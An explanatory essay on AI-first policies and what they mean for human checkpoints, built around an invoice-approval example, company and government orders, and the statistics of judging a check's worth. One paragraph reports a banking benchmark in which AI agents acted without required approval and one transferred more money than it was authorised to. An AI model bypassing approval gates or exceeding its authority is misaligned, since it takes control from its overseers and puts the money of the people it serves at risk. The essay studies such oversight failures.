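# When AI does the work by default and people must justify their place: what happens to human checks

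## What does it mean for a person to have to justify a place in a workflow?

An AI-first policy is an organisation's rule that AI does the work unless someone shows why it should not. Some companies, AI laboratories and governments have adopted such rules since 2025. Managers who once had to justify automating a job must now justify giving it to a person. Much of the argument about these rules concerns employment, but they also affect human checks, especially in consequential workflows, meaning chains of work in which an error does serious damage, is hard to undo, or affects someone's health, money or rights.

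### An invoice and the person who releases the money

Suppose a company buys parts from several hundred suppliers. Before it pays an invoice, someone has to compare the invoice with the purchase order (what the company asked for) and the goods receipt (what the warehouse accepted), a check accountants call three-way matching. This company uses an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps using software tools. The agent reads the invoice, finds the other two documents, lists any discrepancies and recommends whether to pay. A clerk then opens the recommendation and releases or refuses the payment.

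*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a framework for small and medium-sized companies, lists invoice matching among the jobs that suit an AI agent and autonomous high-value payments among those that make a bad starting point. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) includes an invoice-matching task with six supplier invoices. In one version, the warehouse corrects a goods receipt because it has rejected some units, so an invoice that used to match no longer does. An agent that overlooks the correction will recommend paying for goods the company refused.

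The clerk's release is a human checkpoint, a point in a workflow where a person can stop, change or approve a step before it takes effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In the clerk's case, the agent predicts that the documents match and recommends payment, the clerk decides, and the bank transfer executes the decision. Nothing technical requires a person to make the decision. The business system in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) has separate components for capturing invoices, validating them, detecting duplicates, proposing payments and executing them.

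The default is what happens when nobody makes a case for anything else. If a clerk has to release each payment, the default is non-payment, because the money stays in the account when the clerk is off sick. If transfers go out at five o'clock unless the clerk blocks them, the default is payment. The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and whoever carries it loses if there isn't enough. In the first case, the file has to contain enough evidence to satisfy the clerk, while in the second the clerk has to find enough to justify stopping the payment.

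Now an invoice arrives 3 per cent above the order, with a one-line note about shipping costs that nobody can confirm that day. The default determines whether the supplier waits or gets paid. Changing it leaves the agent and the clerk as competent as before, but it changes how doubtful cases are treated, and those are the cases the check exists for.

Each default has a drawback. Suppose the agent produces 400 recommendations a day and the clerk can read 100 of them properly. If every payment needs a release, either 300 suppliers wait or the clerk starts releasing files unread. If payments go out unless blocked, 300 go out without anyone looking at them. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority concedes in its guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale.

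### Four places where the burden can move

An organisation can shift the burden of proof when it hires, when it assigns tasks, when it approves actions and when it reviews work.

| Where the burden moves | What someone must now show | In the invoice example | Route to the clerk's checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | AI cannot do the job | A manager must justify replacing a clerk who leaves | Staffing and workload |
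| Tasks | An attempt with AI fell short | Staff must give matching to the agent before doing it by hand | Habit and practice |
| Approvals | This action should stop | Payment goes out at five o'clock unless the clerk blocks it | Direct |
| Review | This case needs a person | A second AI checks the files and sends the clerk only the exceptions | Direct |

The hiring version is the best known, largely because of a 2025 memo in which Shopify's chief executive told teams to show why AI could not do the work before they asked for more staff. A rule like this limits headcount but does not in itself require anyone to drop a check. The company in the example could decline to replace a departing clerk and still require a release for every payment. The remaining clerk might then face twice as many files. But if clerks used to do the matching by hand and the agent now does it, the remaining clerk might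 have more time for each release than before. The result depends on how the company uses the saved hours, which a hiring rule does not specify.

A rule to try AI first on every task affects human checks more slowly. A clerk who has matched invoices by hand for years knows which supplier bills early and which one's delivery notes are unreliable, but a clerk who has only ever read the agent's summaries may not. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of automation erodes the skills people need to oversee it. It is a position paper that draws on research from many settings, so it gives a reason to look for this effect in a payments office but does not establish that it occurs there. The rule can also affect the checkpoint directly if someone decides to try AI first on releasing payments.

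Changing the rule for approvals alters the clerk's power over each payment, as the five o'clock transfer showed, while changing the rule for review alters which payments the clerk sees. Koch and Wellbrock describe a "standard-case" agent that handles narrowly defined routine cases alone and escalates every deviation to a person for review. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) give a similar example from trading in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, where an agent closes low-scoring alerts itself and passes on any that involve a restricted security or an unknown pattern. They say the risk of such designs lies in the handoff.

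In the case of the corrected goods receipt, an agent working from the old receipt finds three documents that agree. It has no deviation to escalate, so the file never reaches the clerk. A clerk who sees only exceptions can catch only the errors that the system has already marked as doubtful. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists, among other flawed assumptions, the belief that automated systems will hand unusual cases to people. Many systems cannot reliably detect which cases they are likely to get wrong, and some have no mechanism for passing a case to a person.

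### In the loop and on the loop

A person in the loop approves each decision, while a person on the loop watches and steps in when something looks wrong. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) make this loose distinction more precise by defining it in terms of cause and effect. Someone is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without their contribution, and on the loop if the process runs to completion by default but they can prevent, change or override the result.

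An older scale of automation puts approval and veto at neighbouring levels. At one level the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at the next it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between those levels. A "release" button and a "block before five" button could sit on the same screen beside the same information, but if the clerk were off sick, the action would go ahead only under the "block" version.

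By this test, a written instruction to seek approval does not put anyone in the loop, because the agent can still act without approval. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, agents had to obtain approval through a review queue before they took certain financial actions. Google's Gemini took twelve actions without prior approval, and Anthropic's Opus took eleven. In one run, Gemini read a revised request as still pending and transferred $51,800 anyway, though it was authorized to transfer only $43,650. IMDA recommends building limits on higher-risk actions into the system instead of relying on the agent's instructions, and denying an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable.

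The same clerk can be a gate for payments above €10,000 and a switch for the rest. IMDA describes a comparable arrangement in which an agent needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. Baum and Laux also count a supervisor who reads the payment log every Friday as on the loop. That review is an audit rather than a checkpoint, because it happens after the money has gone and can only change how the system handles later payments.

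Practitioners expect more people to move from approving an AI's actions beforehand to monitoring the system and intervening when needed. Nearly all those interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) treated a human in the loop as the present norm, and many anticipated a shift to a human on the loop. One interviewee, speaking about the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and then gradually released as confidence in the system grew. AI agents already require human approval only in some cases. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) reports human approval in 36 per cent of the agent loops in a public collection, mostly where an action is destructive, financial, external or in a live system.

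### A right to approve and influence over the outcome

Even a human check that can stop the work may have little effect on what gets through. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a shift in roles that the phrase "human in the loop" tends to hide, because people use it for the arrangements both before and after the shift. When a clerk uses matching software and then decides, the clerk is the main decision-maker and the AI assists. Once an AI agent runs the process and the clerk intervenes selectively, those roles are reversed.

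In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion piece that offers no measurements, technology executive Tony Bader calls the result a paradox. A procurement director approves the final choice of supplier, but software has already ranked the candidates, filtered the evidence and put one option first. Bader warns that oversight becomes ceremonial when managers must defend every departure from a recommendation. In the invoice example, agreeing with the agent takes one click, while disagreeing means opening three documents and writing an explanation. The approval step itself then puts the burden of proof on the clerk, even though payment still formally needs a release.

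Workers can have a formal right to override an algorithm but little practical ability to use it. EDPS describes such a case in Poland, where employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers had the authority to override the classification, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

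According to research that the EDPS adopts, oversight works only if the overseer has a means of intervening, the information to judge a decision, the freedom to act on that judgement, and intentions that fit the role. The clerk's button provides only the means of intervening. The EU's AI Act sets similar requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 of the Act as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not merely be present. The overseer must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output over other evidence or one's own judgement. Under the text that the European Parliament (2026) adopted in June, the high-risk requirements apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027.

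Moving a person from in the loop to on the loop is therefore not always a loss. Baum and Laux argue that a person who only watches, but is prepared and able to intervene, may give better protection than one who must click "approve" every time and does so without judgement.

### What can become of a checkpoint

When the burden of proof shifts, a checkpoint can disappear, stay in place but lose its content, or move elsewhere.

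Removal is the simplest to recognise. The agent's recommendation goes straight to the bank and no person can stop it first.

A human check can stop working and still look the same on paper. The clerk still releases every payment, but no longer bases the decision on what is in the file. Hsu and colleagues account for this in their proposed standard for financial firms. A firm would state how much its agent does without a person, and the statement would fail if the approval logs showed that people were accepting the agent's work reflexively.

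A moved checkpoint is harder to judge because its effect depends on where it is moved. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that fixes which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling on the total bank transfer. Hardware blocks anything outside those bounds. The director's judgement now comes before the run and applies to the whole of it. That would stop a wildly inflated payroll, but one wrong salary could still go through if the total stayed below the ceiling. The invoice clerk's job could move in the same way, from releasing routine payments to approving new suppliers and changes of bank details. If it moved to a monthly audit instead, the company would lose the check before payment and could only try to recover the money afterwards.

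### What the evidence has to settle

When an AI-first policy takes a person out of a consequential workflow, harmful errors that the person would have stopped may take effect unless something else stops them. The share of harmful errors that a checker stops is its catch rate. A fair comparison looks at the catch rate of the old check, as people actually performed it, and that of whatever replaced it, along with the time and delay each adds. The company loses little protection by taking away the clerk's button if the clerk was already releasing files unread, but it loses a good deal if the clerk was catching duplicate invoices every week and the agent doesn't catch them.

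Researchers can study the effects of rules about approvals and review directly at the checkpoint. The effects of a hiring rule are harder to trace. For a cut in the number of clerks to lead to wrong payments, each clerk must get more files, read them less carefully as a result, and miss errors that nothing else catches. Any of these steps can fail to happen, and a memo about headcount is evidence only for the start of the sequence.

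## What have organisations ordered, and what do the orders say about review?

Most of the AI-first orders known since 2025 specify who must justify using a person but not who should check the AI's work. A company's engineering rules, its contracts or the law may still require checks. But an employee who reads only such an order will learn how much AI to use without learning how carefully to check its work.

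### Orders about hiring

Tobi Lütke, chief executive of Shopify, which makes software for online shops, sent his memo to staff in late March 2025 and soon afterwards posted it on X (Nolan, 2025, *Shopify CEO tells employees to prove AI can’t do jobs*). Workplace Journal's *Shopify CEO calls for reflexive AI use as “baseline expectation”* (2025) quotes most of it. A team that wants more people or a bigger budget must first "demonstrate why they cannot get what they want done using AI". Lütke also wanted AI to dominate the prototype stage of projects, and he added questions about AI use to the forms employees use to assess themselves and each other.

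The memo does not define a sufficient demonstration or name anyone to judge it. It also leaves open whether a team can ask for a new person to check what the AI produces. The only reviews it mentions are of employees and of the business. Suppose a team uses AI to write twice as much code and now needs another reviewer. Under Lütke's rule, it would first have to show that AI could not do the reviewing.

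Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, followed on 28 April 2025 with a memo whose main rules Willison (2025) reproduces. Duolingo would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle, and would consider AI use in hiring and performance reviews. A team would get more staff only if it could not automate more of its work. Read literally, this is stricter than Shopify's rule, because a team must have nothing left to automate in any of its work, not just in the job it wants to fill.

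Von Ahn came closest to discussing review when he wrote about errors. He would rather move quickly and "take occasional small hits on quality" than wait until the technology was perfect, according to the text reprinted in BusinessGhana's *Duolingo will replace contract workers with AI*. Many users objected, and some threatened to quit the app. Three weeks later he posted a clarification, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *No AI, no job*. He wrote that he did not see AI as replacing employees, that the company was hiring as fast as before, and that AI would speed up the work "at the same or better level of quality".

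Those two statements set different standards. The first allows a slightly worse lesson if it goes out sooner. The second requires somebody to compare the AI's lesson with what a person would have written, but von Ahn didn't assign that job to anyone. A clumsy sentence in a Spanish exercise is easy to correct later, so the first standard may have suited much of Duolingo's work, though it would suit a payments office badly.

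Large banks have also been holding down headcount, but their public statements do not require staff to prove that AI cannot do a job. Citigroup required 175,000 employees to take AI training, according to Fortune (2026). Banking Dive reported that Bank of America's chief executive talked of managing headcount through efficiency and new technology, including AI, and that Citigroup and Wells Fargo projected job cuts for 2026. A separate Fortune article (2026) describes banks applying AI to particular functions, including customer service and the monitoring of transactions and trades. Because monitoring is a form of checking, AI can become part of a bank's controls without any AI-first rule.

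### Orders about everyday tasks

Axel Springer, the German publisher that owns Politico, Business Insider and Bild, requires staff to explain any work they do without AI. *Axel Springer's A.I. Edict* (Darcy, 2025) reports that the company's chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, addressed all staff from Berlin on 16 July 2025. He told them that nobody had to explain using AI to prepare a presentation or analyse a document. "You only have to explain if you didn't use AI," he continued, according to MediaPost's *Axel Springer Tells Staff They Only Have To Explain*.

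A journalist who reads a court judgment in full is doing the work and can also check a summary against it. Under Döpfner's reported remarks, a journalist can still ask an AI for a summary and then read the judgment, but needs an excuse to read it without AI. An outside rule partly fills the gap. The German Press Council, the industry's self-regulatory body, holds newsrooms fully responsible for everything they publish, including AI-generated content, according to the broadcaster DW.

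The German news agency dpa also encourages its staff to use AI, but the same short guidelines leave the final decision to a human. Under the June 2026 version (dpa, 2026), AI plays only a supporting role in reporting and does not replace verification.

Duolingo's chief engineering officer, Natalie Glance, turned von Ahn's memo into instructions for engineers. The Inquirer reports that she asked them to treat AI as the default for solving problems, to try it first on every task, and to spend 10 per cent of their time experimenting and learning.

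In *Prime Minister: I will reshape the state to deliver security for working people*, a press release of 12 March 2025, the UK government adopted the "mantra" that nobody should spend substantive time on a task that digital tools or AI can do "better, quicker and to the same high quality and standard". Read literally, this leaves the burden of proof with the advocates of AI, because the rule applies only once AI has met all of those conditions. At Shopify, by contrast, a team with no evidence about whether AI can do the work does not get a new hire.

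The condition protects human work only if someone checks whether it is met, and the press release does not name anyone to do that. Its main example was an AI helper for call-centre staff. In initial tests, the tool could halve the time staff took to answer complex questions, but the release gives no figure for how many of the faster answers were right.

In the same press release, the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to take on a "cottage industry of checkers and blockers". He was attacking regulators, arm's-length bodies and layers of consultation, not officials who check a computer's output. But an official who wanted to keep a manual check on benefit decisions, for example, would have had to defend it while the prime minister was using "checker" as a criticism.

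### Orders that reach approvals and testing

OpenAI's order directly addresses agents' permission to act. Greg Brockman, the company's president, set out its aims in a public post in February 2026. By 31 March, staff were to turn first to an agent for technical tasks, instead of an editor or a command line. The default way of using agents was to be one that the company had explicitly evaluated as safe, and productive enough that most workflows would need no further permissions. Brockman also wanted a specific person to be accountable for any code merged into the shared program. Reviewers were to hold agents' code to at least the standard they applied to code written by people.

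Under the second aim, the company evaluates a way of working once and then lets most actions proceed, instead of asking an engineer to approve each one. A good evaluation could protect better than hundreds of hurried approvals. But it has to cover the tasks that people later give the agent, and an error in it affects everyone who relies on the default.

Making one engineer accountable for merged code gives that engineer a reason to read the change before it goes in, and everyone else knows whom to ask when the change breaks something. It does not give the engineer more time to review, so a surge in agent-written code would leave them in the same position as the clerk with 400 recommendations.

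The Inquirer cites a report by the US broadcaster NPR that Meta planned to have AI assess privacy risks in its products instead of people. Meta described the change more narrowly, saying it was automating "low-risk decisions", such as those about deleting and retaining data, so that its teams could concentrate on complicated ones. On either account, much depends on who or what classifies a decision as low-risk.

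The order with the widest reach came from the US military. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, directed the whole department to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). Any component that refuses a data request from the department's chief AI office must justify the refusal to an under secretary within seven days. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding.

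Another passage calls for the elimination of "blockers" in data sharing, the security approvals that systems need before they can operate, testing and certification, contracting and hiring. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that does not come from statute. The wording could mean that the board removes whatever delays a test or, on a stronger reading, that the test itself counts as a delay to be removed. Hegseth's speech on the order, which Air University reported, has the same ambiguity. He announced that the department now treated barriers in these areas as "operational risks".

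On the stronger reading, a tester who wants another month has to justify the delay. Leaders will weigh that justification against the memorandum's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.) The tester's checks take place before a system enters service. The public text sets no rule on when a person must approve an agent's actions afterwards.

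| Order | What someone must justify | To whom | What the organisation measures | What the order says about review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopify, spring 2025 | A request for more staff or resources | Not specified | Answers about AI use in performance and peer reviews | Nothing about checking AI's work |
| Duolingo, April 2025 | A request for more staff | Not specified | AI use in performance reviews, since dropped | Nothing about checking; accepts small losses of quality |
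| Axel Springer, July 2025 | Doing a task without AI | Not specified | No measure reported | Nothing in the reported remarks |
| UK government, March 2025 | That AI is better, quicker and as good in quality | Not specified | No measure attached to the rule | A quality condition, with nobody named to test it |
| Department of War, January 2026 | Refusing a data request | An under secretary, within seven days | AI use, effect on missions, speed of deployment | Testing and certification appear in the passage on "blockers" |
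| OpenAI, February 2026 | No explicit duty; agents are the expected first choice | Not specified | Progress towards the aims for 31 March | A safety evaluation of the default; a person accountable for merged code; no lower bar for reviewers |

### The executives' reasons

Lütke argued that using AI well takes practice, and that a rule makes people practise. In his experience, many employees type one request, get a poor answer and give up, so only those who are already keen respond to an invitation to experiment. He applied the rule to himself and his executives too. He also argued that in a company growing by 20 to 40 per cent a year, everyone has to improve at that rate to keep their place.

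Von Ahn's reason was the amount of teaching material Duolingo needed. He wrote that producing it by hand would have taken decades and that learners should not have to wait. Micha Kaufman, who runs the freelance marketplace Fiverr, told his staff to automate their own jobs. He told the Washington Post, in a report the Inquirer carried, that he wanted to move people to work only they could do, including work that calls for human judgement.

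Starmer made the argument most relevant to the burden of proof in a podcast interview reported by PublicTechnology (2025). He described a "human inhibition" in government, where most people want change but nobody wants to be responsible for a change that goes wrong. Officials rarely get the blame for delays when they keep a slow process, but they will certainly get it if they replace the process and the new one fails. If that is right, the old default already favoured existing procedures, whatever their merits.

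A government review of digital spending, published alongside Starmer's speech, found a similar bias in how departments fund projects. The detail required in a business case for a digital project could be too onerous or even prohibitive, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI ‘mantra’ to drive UK government ‘digitalisation’*. Departments had to justify new systems at length but could keep old ones without justifying them.

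These are good reasons to make people try AI, but weaker reasons to let its output take effect unchecked, because trying and releasing carry different risks. Shopify's rule on prototypes carries little risk, since a bad prototype wastes an afternoon and the team finds out before any customer does. When an agent is tried on live payments, the experiment itself can do damage. Of the leaders quoted here, Hegseth addresses that second kind of risk most openly, and he accepts it because he believes a slower military would be in greater danger.

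### What staff did, and what employers counted

An order is evidence of what an executive wanted, but staff may already work that way or may be slow to comply. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) measures use in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. By that measure, the average engineer at the company had already shifted most of their use of OpenAI's products to Codex, its agent, by December 2025, two months before Brockman's post. The legal, finance and recruiting departments did the same around April 2026. By June, Codex accounted for more than 85 per cent of the output tokens of the average OpenAI worker.

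Those figures compare Codex with ChatGPT, the company's chatbot. They do not show what share of tasks staff still did by hand, or how much of the output anyone read. OpenAI (2026) reported in May that routine low-risk actions ran without stopping for approval, and that a second AI could approve some of the remaining requests in place of the user.

One OpenAI team went further and banned handwritten code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the team built a product in five months with Codex writing every line, including the tests. Lopopolo estimates that this took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. His motto was "Humans steer. Agents execute." The product was an internal trial version with some outside testers. That made it a sensible place for the experiment, but the results are a poor guide to systems where a fault reaches the public.

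Elsewhere, practice has lagged. *‘I’m not going to force you’* (Munis, 2026) reports that more than a third of employees in a global survey by the software company WalkMe had skipped AI on some tasks because it would interrupt their work or take longer. Changes in Shopify's headcount are hard to attribute to its memo. Computing's *Shopify CEO to employees* reports 8,300 employees at the end of 2023 and 8,100 a year later, after much larger cuts in 2022 and 2023. The finance chief was already talking of keeping headcount roughly flat in March 2025, before the memo became public.

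Employers that wanted compliance needed a way to measure it, and AI use is easier to count than good work. Some now require staff to use a set number of tokens or log a certain amount of time on AI platforms, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). Amazon set a target for AI use. Meta employees ran a leaderboard, which no longer exists, of the company's 250 heaviest token users. Munis describes a more careful scheme at Omnisend, a marketing-software company, where outstanding AI users could earn a raise of 2 to 4 per cent. Omnisend considers the time and money they save, the results of their AI workflows, and how many colleagues adopt those workflows.

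Counting tokens rewards employees for generating work but not for checking it, which is a problem where review matters. An employee who has an agent write a report uses thousands of tokens. Another who spends an hour checking that report against its sources may use none, and so looks less productive. Arvind Karunakaran, a management researcher at Stanford, told the Post that people can use a lot of tokens without creating much value. In research he co-authored, compulsory AI use sometimes raised productivity at first, but over time employees tended to feel devalued and looked for ways to comply mindlessly.

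### Where organisations retreated

Duolingo has withdrawn its rule that staff must show AI use to get a good performance review. Von Ahn explained in April 2026 that employees had begun to ask whether the company wanted them to use AI for its own sake. Munis reports that he told them doing the job well mattered most, AI could often help, and "if it can't, I'm not going to force you to do that". He did not address the rule on new staff. He had earlier conceded that the original memo "did not give enough context" and insisted that the company had never laid off full-time employees, Coacci (2025) reported in *Duolingo CEO admits his controversial AI memo ‘did not give enough context’*.

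Klarna, a Swedish payments company, partly reversed its staff cuts. Its workforce had shrunk by 38 per cent between 2022 and 2024, which its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, attributed partly to not replacing staff who left and partly to AI, according to LeadDev's *Why companies are really going AI-first* (2025). In May 2025 he told Bloomberg that the company had gone too far in cutting costs. Klarna told the Post that it recognised AI's limits in "nuanced interactions" and planned to recruit more human gig workers. But it kept investing in AI, and gig workers are not permanent staff like those it had lost.

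In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice system to answer calls. The staff union challenged the cuts, and in August the bank reversed its decision, admitting that it had been wrong to judge the jobs unnecessary and offering the workers a way to stay. The dispute forced a test of the claim that the work no longer needed people, but only after the bank had announced the cuts. Without a union, the workers might not have got that test.

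Klarna and the Australian bank wanted people to talk to customers, and neither case involved bringing back someone to approve an AI's decisions. Poor service is easy to notice because customers complain and queues grow. But a missing approval step can go unnoticed until an error gets through that it would have caught, so companies that removed too many checks would have less reason to restore them, at least for a while.

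Other employers have pulled back because of cost or irritation. The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) reported in July that incentives were changing as the bills for AI tools became a financial strain. In November, *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) described a recruitment firm whose chief executive banned machine-written messages from internal communication after her staff flooded her with them.

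The same article covers a series of experiments led by Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Supervisors had to decide whether to trust an employee's report. They knew whether the employee had used AI, but did not judge the quality of the work. They trusted employees who had not used AI 68 per cent of the time, and employees who had used it 24 per cent of the time. An employee who must use AI but loses trust by admitting it has a motive to keep quiet, and a reviewer who does not know which parts came from AI has less idea where to look.

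### How common such rules are

*Flourishing in the AI Workforce* (2025), a study by the British standards body BSI, gives the nearest thing to a count of organisations that consider AI before hiring. The polling company FocalData questioned more than 850 business leaders in Australia, China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US in August 2025. Of these, 31 per cent said their organisation explored AI solutions before considering a human hire, and about two-fifths expected it to do so within five years.

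That figure probably overstates how many had a rule like Shopify's at the time. A manager can consider AI first out of habit, without anyone having to prove that a person is needed and without losing the new post if the evidence is weak. The poll is also more than a year old, and its question was about hiring, so it doesn't show how many organisations have changed the default for approving an AI's actions or reviewing its work.

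## Why is it hard for a human check to prove its worth?

A human check is hard to justify because its benefit is the losses it prevents, while the clerk's salary and the delay in paying suppliers are plain every working day. When the clerk refuses a duplicate invoice, the accounts look just as they would if nobody had sent it. Unless someone records refusals, the finance director sees only the salary. A manager who must show why AI cannot do the job, as at Shopify, therefore has plenty of evidence against the check and little in its favour.

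Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-written page of company figures. One compares it with the original filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the page, likes it and finishes in six. Measured by time alone, the second analyst has saved 28 minutes, although both errors are still there for someone else to deal with. In a large company, that person may work in another department, so removing a check often hurts a different budget from the one that paid for it.

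*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that some organisations report producing large volumes of code with AI while still requiring human approval, but the volume doesn't show whether the approval ever changed a decision.

### The break-even rule

Factories faced a similar question about inspection long ago. In 1986 W. Edwards Deming, an American expert on quality control, proposed dividing the cost of inspecting one piece by the cost of accepting a defective one. If the share of defective pieces is lower than the result, inspecting every piece costs more than it saves, as Baudin (2017) explains. Deming's formula leaves out the defects that an inspector misses. With the catch rate added, the rule is to keep the check if

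p × c × L > k

where p is the rate of harmful errors, c is the catch rate, L is the loss from each error that gets through, and k is the cost of one review. The left side is the average loss that a review prevents.

Suppose the invoice agent makes a harmful error in 1 of every 2,000 recommendations, and each error that gets through costs $20,000. The clerk catches half of these errors, and a review costs $4. The average review then prevents a loss of 1/2,000 × 0.5 × $20,000, or $5, so the check is worth keeping. The check breaks even if the clerk catches 40 per cent of the errors. At 30 per cent, the average review prevents a loss of only $3, and the company would do better without it.

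The cost of a review should include any payments the clerk delays or refuses by mistake. A company that records only the machine errors its clerk corrects will overrate the clerk. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends recording the errors a reviewer corrects, the errors the reviewer accepts, the correct results the reviewer changes needlessly, and the doubtful cases that go to someone else.

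Review costs also differ greatly between kinds of work. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that a tool can pay for itself even if people review everything, as long as checking is much cheaper than doing the work, as when the tool copies fields from a document. The tool does not pay for itself where checking takes nearly as much effort as making the decision. This suggests making a check cheaper, rather than removing it, when it fails the test. If a clearer screen cut the cost of a review from $4 to $2, even the clerk who catches 30 per cent would be worth keeping.

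The rule uses averages, so it suits a company that can absorb an occasional $20,000 loss better than one that a single error could bankrupt. It also relies on the error rate staying the same after the check is removed. The rate may rise if a dishonest supplier has avoided billing twice because a person reads the invoices.

### What a trial can show

The company can work out the cost of a review from its payroll, but it has to estimate the error rate and the catch rate from rare events. Suppose it runs a trial of 1,000 invoices with the clerk who catches half the errors. The chance that the batch contains no harmful errors is (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000, or 61 per cent. The chance that the clerk catches none, either because there were none or because the clerk missed them, is (1 − 1/4,000)^1,000, or 78 per cent.

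So the trial has a 78 per cent chance of showing $4,000 spent and nothing prevented, even though this clerk is worth keeping. In the other 22 per cent of cases, the clerk stops at least one $20,000 error and the check looks like a bargain. The saving would average $5,000 over many such trials, but no single trial can show that figure because the losses come in units of $20,000.

The clerk who catches only 30 per cent has an 86 per cent chance of catching nothing, so a trial with no catches barely helps to tell the two clerks apart. A manager who first thought the company was equally likely to have the better or the worse clerk should still put the chance of the better one at 47.5 per cent after that result.

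A full year of records helps only a little. A clerk who reviews 100 invoices a day gets through 25,000 in 250 working days. This review costs $100,000, and the clerk must stop five errors to cover it. The better clerk has about a one-in-four chance of stopping fewer than five, while the worse one has about a one-in-three chance of stopping five or more.

The company could test the agent instead of the clerk. If an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper limit on its rate is roughly 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of this "rule of three" when some were reporting no complications from keyhole operations. By the same rule, the company needs about 6,000 error-free cases to rule out an error rate above 1 in 2,000. An agent that averaged one error in 2,000 cases would have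 only a 5 per cent chance of handling 6,000 without an error.

The clerk misses half the errors, so the clerk's approval doesn't show that an invoice is error-free. Someone has to audit all 6,000 invoices more carefully, which would take 60 working days at 100 a day. If the developer replaces the agent's underlying model during that time, the earlier results are for a different system. The audit also has to grow as agents improve, since ruling out an error rate above 1 in 20,000 takes about 60,000 cases without an error.

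### One result, two verdicts

Suppose the trial of 1,000 invoices ends and a careful audit finds no harmful errors. If the clerk's manager has to prove that the check is worth keeping, it will be dropped, because the manager can't point to any loss it prevented. If whoever wants to remove the clerk has to prove that the check is useless, it will be kept, because 1,000 clean cases rule out only error rates above 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a clerk who caught half the errors would save $30 a case.

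| | Clerk catches 50% of errors | Clerk catches 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss prevented per review | $5 | $3 |
| Cost per review | $4 | $4 |
| Worth keeping? | Yes | No |
| Chance of no catches in 1,000 cases | 78% | 86% |
| Verdict after a clean trial, if someone must justify the check | Remove | Remove |
| Verdict after a clean trial, if someone must justify removing it | Keep | Keep |

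Each burden gives the right verdict on one clerk and the wrong verdict on the other. The trial has no influence on either.

Statisticians have a similar problem when their data contain no events, because the answer then depends heavily on their prior, the belief they started with. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, addresses the use of such priors. An analyst has to state a prior and can defend it for each case, whereas an AI-first policy applies one starting assumption to every team, whatever its work.

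### When engineers had to prove danger

Official inquiries into the loss of two American space shuttles describe what happened when people who doubted that a flight was safe had to prove that it wasn't. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast temperature was well below 53°F (12°C), the lowest at which the boosters' seals had flown. The engineers feared that the rubber O-rings would be too stiff to seal the joints in time.

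The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* prints the testimony of Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers. During the teleconference someone asked him to put a number on the danger, and he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get data on how well cold O-rings spring back. He could, however, point to the jet-black grease he had seen between the seals after the coldest earlier launch, a sign that hot gas had got past the first seal. But another participant pointed out that gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F, which seemed to weaken the link with cold.

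After a private discussion of about half an hour, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers and recommended a launch. All seven astronauts died. Normally the contractor had to show that it was ready to fly, but Boisjoly testified that this time it had been "up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe, a description he credited to a colleague. Robert Lund, the Thiokol vice-president who had first presented the advice against launching, remembered the same reversal but said he noticed it only days later.

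The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that the engineers could not have proved that the seals would fail, because five of them held even on that flight. Similarly, an invoice clerk can't prove that the agent will get the next invoice wrong, because it will probably get it right, but the clerk's check can still be worth keeping.

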